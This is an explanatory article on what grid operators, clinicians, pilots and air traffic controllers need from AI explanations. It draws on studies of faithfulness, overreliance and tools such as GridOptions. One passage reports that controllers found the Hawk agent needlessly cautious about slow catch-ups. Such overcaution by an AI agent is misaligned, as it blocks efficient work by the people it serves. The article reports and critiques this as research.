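# What operators in safety-critical industries need from AI explanations

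## Operators, AI advice and what counts as an explanation

An AI explanation is information that comes with an AI system's output and helps a person understand that output or decide whether to act on it. In safety-critical industries, that person is usually an operator, a trained professional who makes or approves safety-relevant decisions as they arise. Examples include grid operators, clinicians, pilots and air traffic controllers. Developers are building AI systems to advise all of them, often with a recommendation, which is a single action or diagnosis that the AI proposes. The explanation should help the operator decide whether to follow the recommendation.

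How much it can help depends on the job, and especially on how long the operator has and what else is at hand.

### Four decisions

A power line heats up as it carries more current, and if an overloaded line disconnects, its load moves onto neighbouring lines, which can lead to a blackout. To prevent this, a grid operator can reroute power by changing how the lines connect, adjust production, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, 2020). The operator has only minutes to fix an overload that has already begun, but starting up production can take a few hours, so the operator sometimes has to act on a forecast, before anything is wrong. Operators have forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours and can test a remedy in a simulation before applying it, but they still rely largely on experience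 to find one. At the two grid companies in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), operators pick switching actions by hand, although switching is free and the alternatives are expensive. In Marot and colleagues' design, the operator remains responsible for the grid, whatever the AI assistant proposes.

A clinician in an emergency department sees a patient who is short of breath. Heart failure, pneumonia, a flare-up of chronic lung disease and a blood clot in the lung can look much alike at first but need different treatments. The clinician must support the patient's breathing immediately, though the diagnosis may take an hour or several. Over that time, information comes in gradually from the patient's history, a physical examination, oxygen levels, a heart tracing, a chest X-ray and blood tests. The clinician is responsible for the diagnosis, while an AI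 system giving advice may have only the X-ray as input.

When a technical failure, bad weather or a sick passenger prevents a flight from reaching its planned destination, the pilots must choose another airport. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied this choice, called a diversion, in *Beyond Recommendations*. The crew makes the decision after comparing runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival, and reading notices about closed runways or broken equipment. Pilots have tools for all this, but they are often cumbersome and don't connect with each other. The time available depends on the fuel and the nature of the emergency. A fire on board leaves far less time than a passenger with chest pain. Pilots also keep a backup plan ready during normal flight, so much of the thinking happens before any emergency.

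Air traffic controllers have the tightest routine deadline. They keep aircraft safely apart, and a conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum distance between two aircraft. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked controllers to imagine a busy sector at peak traffic, in which an AI system detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of the other. A controller in that position typically has a few minutes to respond, using a radar display, the flight plans and a radio, while managing the rest of the traffic. Controllers bear ultimate responsibility for operational safety, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

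All four operators are responsible for decisions that an AI system may have shaped, but they differ in how far they can test its advice before acting on it. The grid operator can often run the proposed action through a simulation, and the clinician can order another test. The controller mostly has to judge the advice by eye.

### Forms of explanation

Definitions of explainability tend to be broad. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which reviews existing definitions, describes it as a system's ability to provide information that helps a human understand the system. Quite different things fit that description:

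- A confidence score is an estimate of how likely the AI's output is to be right, such as 80% for heart failure.
- A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to the output; drawn over an image such as an X-ray, it is a heat map.
- Similar cases are past situations that resemble the present one, together with how they turned out.
- Reasons in words are sentences that connect the output to particular facts, for example that the nearest airport's runway is too short.
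- A contrast with an alternative is an account of why the AI proposed one action and not another, such as a turn instead of a climb.
- The consequences of several options are forecasts of what would follow from each, such as the load on every line after three different switching actions.

Many of these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. For example, a developer can train a text generator on explanations that people have written and attach it to a diagnostic model. The text may read well, but nothing guarantees that it matches what the diagnostic model computed.

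The forms also differ in what they describe. A feature attribution describes the model, while a forecast of line loads describes the grid and would be just as informative if a colleague had suggested the switching action. Fennedy and colleagues give an example from air traffic control, where a tool can inform the controller about traffic by displaying "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" while its internal logic stays hidden. They call such a tool explainable but not transparent.

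### Faithful, plausible and checkable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. It is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. It is checkable if the operator can test its claims against instruments, records or a simulation in the time available. People often create problems by treating these three qualities as one, "a good explanation".

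*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about models that process language, describes a hypothetical case in which an explanation is plausible and useful but not faithful to the model. A system answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their performance improves. Yet the highlighting has no connection to how the model reached any answer, and users have no instrument or record they could use to check whether a given word mattered.

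The case also shows that better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Decisions will improve if explanations merely tend to look more convincing when the model is right. Asking operators whether an explanation is accurate doesn't establish faithfulness either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Operators' approval is evidence only of plausibility, so faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself.

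A complete printout of a neural network's arithmetic would be faithful, but no pilot could use it. An operator can check the message about converging flight paths on the radar display, and it may well be true even if something else in the data triggered the alert. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with models that combine images and text, concludes from the definition of faithfulness that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct without being faithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by another route.

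If an operator can check that the stated reason is true, the explanation may be enough for the decision at hand, even if the model didn't use that reason. Suppose an AI system proposes heart failure and the accompanying text mentions fluid at the base of both lungs. The clinician looks at the X-ray, finds the fluid, and now has a reason for the diagnosis that doesn't depend on the AI. But suppose the model had responded to signs that the image came from the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients. The clinician would have no warning that the model will fail at a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone. To see where the model is likely to go wrong next, operators need a faithful explanation, one that gives the reason the model actually used.

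*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) holds that a test of faithfulness supports an explanation only if the test could have refuted it. The same applies to an operator's checks. A controller can check the statement that two aircraft will pass within three miles of each other in five minutes, but no reading on any display could contradict the statement that "the overall traffic picture favours a left turn". The check must also be quick enough for the operator's work. A grid operator preparing for the evening peak can wait twenty minutes for a simulation, but a claim that took that long to check would be useless to a controller.

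Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adopts this view.

### The European aviation regulator's definition

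In Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines operational explainability as the capability to give end users "understandable, reliable and relevant information with the appropriate level of detail", and at the appropriate time, on how an AI application produces its results. These end users include flight crews, controllers and maintenance engineers.

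Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need a different kind of explanation, which EASA calls development and post-operations explainability. The definition is almost the same but omits the reference to timing, which makes sense because an investigator can spend weeks on one output. They may also need an explanation of the whole model, while EASA expects explanations of single outputs to be simpler and more accessible to people who are not AI experts.

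The definition combines more than one of the three properties. An explanation has to be faithful to give information on how an application produces its results. But EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the user can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate, which is closer to checkable. The line about converging flight paths would be relevant in this sense but reveal nothing about how the software works. Issue 02 requires applicants to ensure that explanations are valid, but it covers this in one sentence and doesn't suggest how to do it. It gives fairly thorough guidance on relevance, detail and timing. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which extends the guidance to further AI techniques and to more autonomous systems.

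### Relying on the AI too much or too little

Operators can follow an AI when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). In experiments, both are common enough that a human and an AI together often do worse than one of them alone, as Zhang and colleagues note in their review of earlier studies. The aviation regulator EASA (2026) also warned, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that operators may over-trust or under-trust what an AI system produces.

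An explanation can lead operators to reject less good advice but follow more bad advice, so a single figure for "trust" or "acceptance" can mislead. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, operators reject 18 of the right recommendations and follow 4 of the 10 wrong ones. With a persuasive explanation, they reject only 9 right ones but follow 8 wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 76 cases to 89, and misjudged recommendations fall from 22 to 17. But overreliance doubles, and a controller who follows bad advice may cause far more harm than one who ignores good advice and finds another safe solution.

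### How much different kinds of evidence are worth

Interviews are the weakest evidence of whether an explanation leads operators to better decisions. They are a good way to learn what operators want to know, but operators are not always right about what would help them. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers by video call about an imaginary AI system, so the controllers never received advice that could be wrong. Ratings are the next weakest evidence. Operators see or use an actual explanation and score it for clarity, usefulness or trust, but these scores mostly measure whether the explanation is plausible.

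Written cases are clearly better because participants have to make a decision. Researchers can plant wrong recommendations among the right ones and count how many operators follow them. But written cases lack the pressure of the job and most of the other information an operator would consult. Simulators restore much of that. Zhang and colleagues' study comes close to a simulation. In it, 32 professional pilots made a series of diversion decisions with different versions of a working prototype, and the researchers compared overreliance and decision times. Still, participants in any simulation know that nobody will get hurt, and they may expect the researchers to have set traps.

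Evidence from daily service ranks highest, but it is scarce. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool that presents evidence for and against several possible actions, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company. Installing a tool doesn't by itself show that its explanations work. Someone also has to record what the AI proposed, what the operator did and what happened next. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently. Serious AI errors may also be too rare in service to reveal much about overreliance.

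A study's participants can matter as much as its setting. Zhang and colleagues observe that most experiments on AI recommendations have given simple, artificial tasks to lay people, who lack the knowledge an operator would use to spot a mistake. It also matters whether the AI was ever wrong. A study that gives clinicians written cases and some deliberately wrong recommendations can reveal more about overreliance than a simulator session in which every recommendation was right.

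## Finding out what operators ask

Developers of AI tools for air traffic control have often designed an explanation first and asked controllers about it at the end, with disappointing results. Fennedy and colleagues describe two trials, published in 2022 and 2023, in which controllers preferred the version of a tool without explanations. In a third project, more detailed explanations had no clear effect on whether controllers accepted the advice. The explanations may not have covered what controllers wanted to know. When one team displayed the factors behind a predicted take-off delay, for example, controllers complained that the factors were not operationally relevant.

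Finding out what operators ask costs little compared with building the wrong display. There are several ways to do it, and each misses something.

### Ways of asking

In interviews, people struggle to describe what they would want from a tool they have never used. Air traffic controllers are in this position. Their current tools predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts, but no system in operation suggests how to resolve them, as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

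Asking operators about a specific event they experienced brings out details that a general question would miss. Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, used this technique, called the Critical Decision Method, with eight professional pilots. They asked each pilot to recall a particularly difficult diversion, or a simulator exercise if the pilot had never had to divert. The researchers sketched a timeline as the pilot talked, showed it to the pilot for corrections, and then asked what information the pilot had used and how they had picked an airport. One pilot explained that if the landing gear failed to come down, he would need to know whether the airport's fire service could lay a foam carpet and evacuate 180 people. The method relies on memory, though, and people remember dramatic events best and often remember their own reasoning as tidier than it was.

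Almost any information sounds useful in an open interview, so researchers can use a card sort to make operators compare their goals. The researcher writes each possible reason for wanting an explanation on a card, discusses the cards with the operator one by one, and then asks the operator to arrange them by importance. The ranking depends heavily on which cards the researcher thought of, although operators can add their own. It also doesn't show whether a particular explanation would serve the goal on a card.

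Operators have habits that they may never think to mention, so researchers have to watch them work. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK control rooms and held discussions with 12 controllers. The tools there gave conflict warnings, not AI recommendations. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts flagged by a tool "were never conflicts", so controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another trusted a tool about 90% of the time and watched it closely in the kinds of situations where it had caught him out before. Controllers also swapped tips about the tools with colleagues on the same shift.

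In a follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe how controllers decide when to check a tool. They remember the unusual cases in which it goes wrong, draw on what they know about how it works, and compare it with their other tools. Their training also forbids them to rely on tools alone. So one question they ask is "Is this one of the situations this tool gets wrong?", which a designer might never hear in an interview about an imaginary AI. However, while observation reveals a great deal about the tools people already have, it provides no direct evidence about a tool they might get.

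In a think-aloud study, operators comment continuously while they use or watch a system, so the researcher can hear where they get confused. The AI doesn't have to exist yet, because a hidden person can produce its output. But talking takes attention, so the method works poorly for fast decisions, and operators who comment on a recommendation don't face the consequences of the decision.

### Eight controllers and eleven goals

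Fennedy and colleagues combined an interview with goal sorting. Their eight licensed controllers, three of them instructors, came from four countries and had almost eight years' experience on average. In sessions of two to three and a half hours, the researchers first asked how instructors had explained things to the controllers during training. They then went back to the imaginary conflict in a busy sector and went through eleven goals, such as making sure the recommendation was safe, settling a disagreement with the AI, or writing a report. For each goal, the controllers said whether they would accept the recommendation, whether they would need an explanation, and what it should contain.

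All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted to know why the AI had treated two similar conflicts differently, and six wanted explanations so they could learn from the AI. Half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the AI, and one of these controllers thought it could completely change their decision. Another said they had no more use for the reasons once they had rejected a recommendation.

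Seven of the eight controllers said they didn't need an explanation when they already agreed with the AI. The eighth wanted one only on request, in situations that weren't urgent. This is reasonable, but it means designers can't rely on on-request explanations to catch mistakes that the controller and the AI share. If both have overlooked the same aircraft, the controller will agree with the recommendation and have no reason to ask for an explanation.

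More surprisingly, five of the eight controllers considered explanations unnecessary when they doubted whether to trust a new system. One pointed out that a person who distrusts the AI will be sceptical of its explanations too. This suggests that a record of good performance would do more to earn a sceptical controller's trust than a well-written explanation.

### During the decision and after it

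When the controllers ranked the goals by importance, the two that had attracted the most requests for explanations came last. Reports had a median rank of 9.25 and briefing a supervisor 9.5, while safety came first with 1.5. With only eight participants, the differences between the ranks were not statistically significant, so the order is only suggestive. But the controllers said they ranked reports and briefings low because these are administrative tasks that don't affect the aircraft they are handling at the time.

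The two results are compatible, because an explanation can be essential for a task that matters little to safety. But a designer who only counted requests would build a tool for writing reports, while one who only looked at the ranking would build a safety display for use during the conflict.

The tool controllers wanted during the conflict would have little in common with the one they wanted afterwards. During the conflict, they wanted safety margins and a few keywords, for example that one aircraft's new heading keeps it clear of another. They didn't need perfect English. They suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar, and they wanted to be able to switch explanations off. For afterwards, they wanted automatic transcripts and recordings of the radar picture with explanations attached to particular moments.

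Two of the controllers thought that even learning from the AI should wait until after the shift. One said that live traffic leaves no room for creativity, because colleagues need to be able to predict what a controller will do. Even a clever solution is a bad one if it takes a minute to explain and the neighbouring controller also has to understand it.

Two controllers liked the idea that, for a report, "AI could write it in a way that protects me". Such a text would be designed to sound plausible, but an accident investigator needs a faithful account. It is safer to save the AI's input, its recommendation and any alternatives at the moment of the decision than to have a text generator reconstruct the reasons later. Only the controller can explain why they followed or rejected the AI's advice, and two controllers insisted that the report should contain their own point of view.

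### Judging the AI as a colleague

Controllers in the UK have commented on working software agents rather than an imaginary system. Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, built the agents, which direct simulated traffic by themselves. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports what controllers said as they watched two of these agents at work.

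The Hawk agent follows rules that its developers drew up from expert interviews and training materials, and it plans only its next instruction. The Falcon agent uses an optimisation algorithm to plan the routes of all the aircraft together. After discussions with controllers, the researchers chose two things to display for any selected aircraft. Coloured circles marked the "relevant aircraft", meaning the other traffic that limits where the selected aircraft can safely and efficiently go. Lines showed the agent's plan, if it had one. A list of recent instructions appeared alongside.

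Controllers judged the agents much as they would judge a colleague, by whether the agent had picked out the right aircraft and was doing what a competent controller would do about them. Hawk once circled an aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that rate it would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups.

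The circle let the controllers name a specific fault instead of guessing why the agent was needlessly careful. A developer can fix that fault, and controllers can watch out for it in the meantime. But the display did not always help. On another occasion, Hawk kept giving an aircraft headings to fly when the aircraft could have gone back to its own navigation, and the controllers couldn't work out why.

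Falcon's displays were harder to follow than Hawk's because they contained more information. The controllers saw the benefit of a complete plan for every aircraft, but one said "it is a lot to interpret". Hawk had no long plans to show, and its reasoning probably looked familiar because its rules came from experts.

An agent could also be safe and easy to understand without winning the controllers' trust. Carvell and colleagues describe how trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. An agent that relies on a correction five minutes later may never bring two aircraft too close together, but its work would look bad to a controller. Designers can find standards like this in the training syllabus before they interview anyone.

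These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part, and the controllers only watched, without managing traffic or making decisions themselves. The agents made what the controllers considered mistakes, but nobody measured how many mistakes the controllers missed.

A controller's agreement with a circle also doesn't establish that the circle is faithful. For Hawk, a circle marks any aircraft that poses a risk to the selected one. Falcon starts with the aircraft that affect the selected one's most efficient route, then adds others that affect those, and so on. Because circles mean different things for the two agents, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on the simulator behind Project Bluebird, calls for checking what counts as relevant separately for each agent.

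### What pilots want to know

Pilots' answers have been fairly consistent. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot without showing them any AI system. The pilots particularly wanted reasons when a suggestion differed from what they expected. But they talked less about trust than about whether the AI would cope with complicated situations or just give them more work.

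In the 2023 interviews, the pilots described their own diversions, and then the researchers showed them two mock-ups, neither with a working AI behind it. One ranked airports by criteria that the pilot had set, and the other only flagged risks, such as an approaching storm. The pilots wanted to know the reasons for a ranking or a warning, how old the data was and where it came from. None of the eight asked how the system worked. Pilots who tried a working prototype in Zhang and colleagues' later diversion experiment had similar priorities. Their main question was "How does the information fit my intention?"

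Seven of the eight pilots in the 2023 interviews said they had to be able to rely on the system and did not want to wonder in an emergency whether it was correct. One said that if he had to do that, "it occupies me more than making the decision myself". Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five would make their own decision before looking at it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pilots know the system will miss things but don't want questioning it to become their main job. Any check therefore has to be very quick. For example, the time of a weather report should appear next to the weather.

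Operators do sometimes need to know how an AI works. The UK controllers used this knowledge, which they had gained through training and experience, to recognise when a tool might be wrong. Pilots may need it too, well before the emergency. Four of the eight said they would want to get to know the system during normal flights.

### Two advisory systems from the German Aerospace Center

The German Aerospace Center used most of these methods in turn while developing its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which rates airports for a diversion. The team began with pilot interviews and videos of simulated emergencies (Würfel, Djartov and colleagues, 2023, *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*). It then had pilots think aloud with a simple mock-up that showed faked AI results (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024, *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS*).

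This work led to the idea of giving pilots "chunks" of information from the AI's calculations and letting them work out the reasons with their own knowledge. For example, a pilot who sees a low rating next to a strong crosswind can connect the two without a written explanation.

Seven airline pilots then tried a working version in five emergencies in a simulator. They generally said they could understand what the AI was showing them, but some misread the small green and red arrows that indicated how important a factor was to the AI, thinking they forecast a trend. Red values also caused confusion, as some pilots took them to be outside the permitted limits while others thought the AI merely considered them bad. Interviews about an imaginary system would not have revealed these misunderstandings. A master's thesis by Ternus (2024) describes a simpler failure in a rehearsal of a later version,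 in which one participant never realised that clicking on a message would open an explanation.

A second system from the same centre recommends three airports at a time. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)* (Niermann, Küls and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that tested its interface with 18 airline pilots. The pilots always asked first for the fuel on board and the remaining flying time, although other cockpit displays already show both. They also wanted the weather forecast to cover the whole period up to landing. The interface lets pilots look up the source and age of every item, and replace the third airport with one they choose to see why it scored lower.

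Choosing an airport by hand can take up to 20 minutes, during which an airliner covers about 280 kilometres, so some airports go out of reach while the crew is still deciding. Niermann and colleagues do not report whether pilots chose better airports with the system than without it.

### What clinicians want to know

Clinicians work in a wider range of conditions, so it matters which ones are interviewed. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) spoke to six clinicians from intensive care and four from emergency departments in Toronto. Half were still in specialist training. All ten already knew something about clinical tools based on machine learning, and clinicians with no experience of these tools might well have asked for other things. The researchers began by asking what each clinician understood by "explainability", and they gave the intensive-care clinicians a concrete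 example, a tool that estimates the risk of a cardiac arrest.

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) reports on two group interviews with seven intensive-care doctors and nurses in Bristol. No consultants, the most senior doctors, could take part because of staff shortages, although they would often have to answer for a decision made with the AI's help. Group interviews can also make junior staff reluctant to disagree with a colleague.

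Zhang and colleagues discuss two other studies of clinicians alongside their 2023 interviews. In one, the clinicians, much like the pilots, did not want to reassess how far to trust the AI for every decision. In the other, pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, used software that searched for similar medical images and let them adjust the search. When a result surprised them, they adjusted the search to find out whether the software had made an error or they had overlooked something. Unlike the pilots, they were curious about how the algorithm worked, possibly because they had time to experiment.

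### A worked list for one decision

Operators' stated preferences do not predict which explanation will lead to better decisions. Five of the eight pilots in the 2023 interviews preferred the mock-up that ranked airports, yet five also praised the chance to plan ahead during normal flight, which only the other mock-up was designed to offer. The pilots had not used either one, and they disagreed about which would be quicker in an emergency. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of the German advisory system and found that showing pilots more did not necessarily increase their trust. It did help them judge whether they trusted the system the right amount, which is arguably more valuable.

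Interviews and observation can still supply a list of questions for a designer to answer and then test. Suppose an AI system recommends turning aircraft A to the right to keep it clear of aircraft B, and the controller has about three minutes. Based on what controllers have said and done, the list might look like this:

| When | What the controller asks | Explanation that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
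| In training | Where does this tool tend to go wrong? | Similar cases: past traffic in which it raised false alarms or missed a conflict |
| On seeing the recommendation | Which aircraft is this about? | A reason in a few words, with the aircraft circled on the radar |
| Before accepting | How far apart will they pass? | Consequences: the smallest predicted distance, and when it will occur |
| Before accepting | Will the turn cause trouble in the next sector? | Consequences of two or three options |
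| On disagreeing | Why not turn aircraft B? | A contrast with that alternative, on request |
| Briefing a supervisor | Why was this the safest option? | The predicted consequences of each option, as they stood at the time |
| Writing a report | What did the AI recommend, and what did I do? | A recording of the radar picture and the recommendation, plus the controller's own reasons |
| Reviewing the shift | Why did it treat two similar conflicts differently? | A contrast between the two cases, alongside the recordings |

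Three minutes is not enough time to answer every question a controller has before acting. The explanation should first give the aircraft involved and the distance between them, because the controller needs both for any decision and can check them on the radar. The question about two similar conflicts can wait until the end of the shift, but it is harder to answer correctly. The answer describes the model rather than the traffic, so it could teach the controller something false unless the developers have tested whether it describes the model accurately.

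## Choosing between one recommendation and several options

The questions at the end of the previous section assumed that the AI proposes one action, a right turn for aircraft A. Instead of proposing an action, the display could show the effects of turning A, turning B or changing an altitude, and let the controller choose. It makes sense to decide between these designs before working on wording or graphics, because the decision determines what there is to explain.

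### The argument for evidence instead of answers

In the position paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues for leaving out the recommendation. He describes two imaginary friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what you should do, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you bring up, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would rather have, only three of more than 100 people picked Bluster. Most AI decision support works like Bluster. Miller calls AI that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

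Miller starts from the observation that underreliance and overreliance are both common. Explanations were supposed to fix this, but many people don't engage with them enough to make better decisions. Miller thinks this is partly because a recommendation focuses people on one possibility, and the explanation then gives them more reasons for it. Even explanations that compare the recommendation with an alternative tend to be one-sided. If a tool recommends turning aircraft A and the controller asks "Why not turn aircraft B?", a conventional answer lists the drawbacks of turning B. An evaluative tool would also give the advantages of turning B and the drawbacks of turning A.

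Miller also argues that evaluative AI suits the way experts think. They use intuition to pick out a few likely answers, then look for evidence on each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds more widely, a long list of options won't help operators much unless they can also test the one they favour.

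Miller outlines a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, without ranking them. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

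The approach was only a sketch, but Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Towards the New XAI*, using a statistical method that scores how strongly each fact counts for or against a hypothesis. Participants who received this evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received recommendations, but they also showed slightly more underreliance. Whether the evidence is better overall than a recommendation depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

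### The argument for one recommendation

Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that leave room to explore, and he expects it to demand more mental effort than a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) suggests critical infrastructure as a good setting for it, but only if the decision maker has time to weigh the evidence, which a controller at peak traffic does not have.

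Grid operators may also already have too much to look at. Marot and colleagues describe control rooms with dozens of screens and few indications of what to do about the problems on them. A recommendation would at least give operators less to consider. But Marot and colleagues also warn that operators who get used to persuasive recommendations could gradually lose their knowledge of the grid and lack it when the system fails.

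The right number of options may depend on how far ahead the operator is looking. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes three kinds of AI support, based on two sessions in which grid operators thought aloud at work. A day ahead, weather forecasts diverge, so the AI should help the operator explore groups of plans for different forecasts. Within the day, it should help build a set of plans that the operator can adopt as conditions change. Once a line has failed, the operator knows the state of the grid and needs a single plan quickly.

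Several options are useful partly because they protect against a wrong forecast, and that protection matters less as the event gets closer. Even in the emergency arrangement, the operator tells the AI which region to focus on and sets a limit of five minutes before seeing a plan. Koster and colleagues propose this design but have not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

### GridOptions, step by step

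The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses GridOptions, a tool that offers several options. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, which covers part of the regional grid with nine substations whose internal connections operators can rearrange. In a substation, power lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, which pushes power onto other routes and can relieve an overloaded line. Nine substations allow far too many combinations for a person to try.

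The software starts from forecasts of production and consumption for the next day. For each permitted arrangement of the substations, it calculates the load on every line, both in normal operation and after the failure of any single component. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for long periods and combines them into plans for the whole day, called strategies. It then selects 20 to 30 strategies that differ in the substations they use and in what they trade off. Finally, the simulator that operators already use for their studies recalculates the line loads for the selected strategies.

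The operator goes through the results in roughly this order:

1. The operator opens the tool and selects the day and the version of the forecast.
2. An overview shows the default strategy, in which every coupler stays closed. It gives the highest line loading for each hour, with yellow and red marking values above the warning thresholds. The operator finds the congested hours and opens a table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.
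3. If something has to be done, the operator adds alternative strategies to the overview and compares them.
4. For a promising strategy, the operator opens the table of line loadings again to check what happens to each line.
5. A drawing of each substation shows exactly which switches to operate.

In one example, switching two substations in the morning clears the overloads for all but one hour of the day. The operator sees this benefit on the same screen as the drawbacks, which are the remaining hour of overload, the two substations to switch and the extra open couplers. Fairly simple strategies can generally reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

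The developers soon found that an operator can have too many options. A new set of strategies every day risked overloading operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist. The software recalculated the loadings every day, but the developers changed the list only about once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. The shortlist may omit the best strategy for an unusual day, but operators will know every strategy on it.

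The developers consider GridOptions a form of evaluative AI, but it only partly fits Miller's description because operators can't enter a plan of their own and get evidence on it. The first version gave evidence only on strategies the software had found, though the developers listed interactive calculations as a possible extension. Operators can check the evidence, since it concerns line loadings and comes from a simulator they know, but the simulated consequences may not be faithful to the AI's own calculation.

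### What the 2025 evaluation measured

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator completed 11 small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire about trust. Four operators completed the tasks without any help. The average trust score was 69.2 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. The questionnaire asked about AI decision support in general as well as this tool, so the score doesn't show how far operators trusted any particular strategy.

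The usability score was much higher, at 91.7 out of 100, but it came from only three of the eight operators. The researchers had picked two of the three because they did so well in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the ratings. This was a sensible way to test whether the tool suits people who have mastered it, but it provides little evidence about the two operators who had needed help more often. The same three rated their workload at zero, the lowest possible score, in a session with a few set tasks and no emergency.

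The most important limitation is that no test included a poor proposal from the AI. Operators found the right tables and read them correctly, but the strategies in those tables were sound, so the study provides no evidence about overreliance or whether operators would have noticed a bad strategy. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest further tests. One way to fill it would be to plant a strategy that looks excellent in the overview but depends on a substation where a maintenance crew is working, and count how many operators choose it.

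### Newer work from TenneT and AI4REALNET

For his thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), Stef Koster watched eight TenneT operators over two half shifts. The operators compared the options from GridOptions with their own judgement, which is how evaluative AI is supposed to work. But he also watched an operator deal with an overload missing from the forecast. The loading on one connection rose to 110% of its limit and then to 120%. The operator thought of two ways to reroute the power, but simulations showed that neither was enough. He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left less protection against another failure, and arranged for producers to cut their output.

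The cause was a plant that had declared zero output but was producing 70 megawatts. GridOptions would have helped little here, because it uses the same forecasts. Koster also observed that operators had no time to explore options while dealing with an urgent overload.

More recent research suggests that a list of options can mislead by what it leaves out. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds every best trade-off among four goals: low line loadings, few open couplers, few changes and little time away from the default arrangement. A plan is on the list if no other plan is at least as good on all four goals and better on at least one. For a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, the method took less than three minutes once the line loadings had been calculated.

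The researchers compared the exact method with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies plans and keeps the better ones. The search missed some plans that would have cleared the overloads with very little switching. An operator comparing the plans it did find could not have known that a simpler one existed. GridOptions uses a different search, which the study did not test. The exact method relies on a simplified calculation that ignores voltage problems, so operators would still need to run a full simulation before using a plan.

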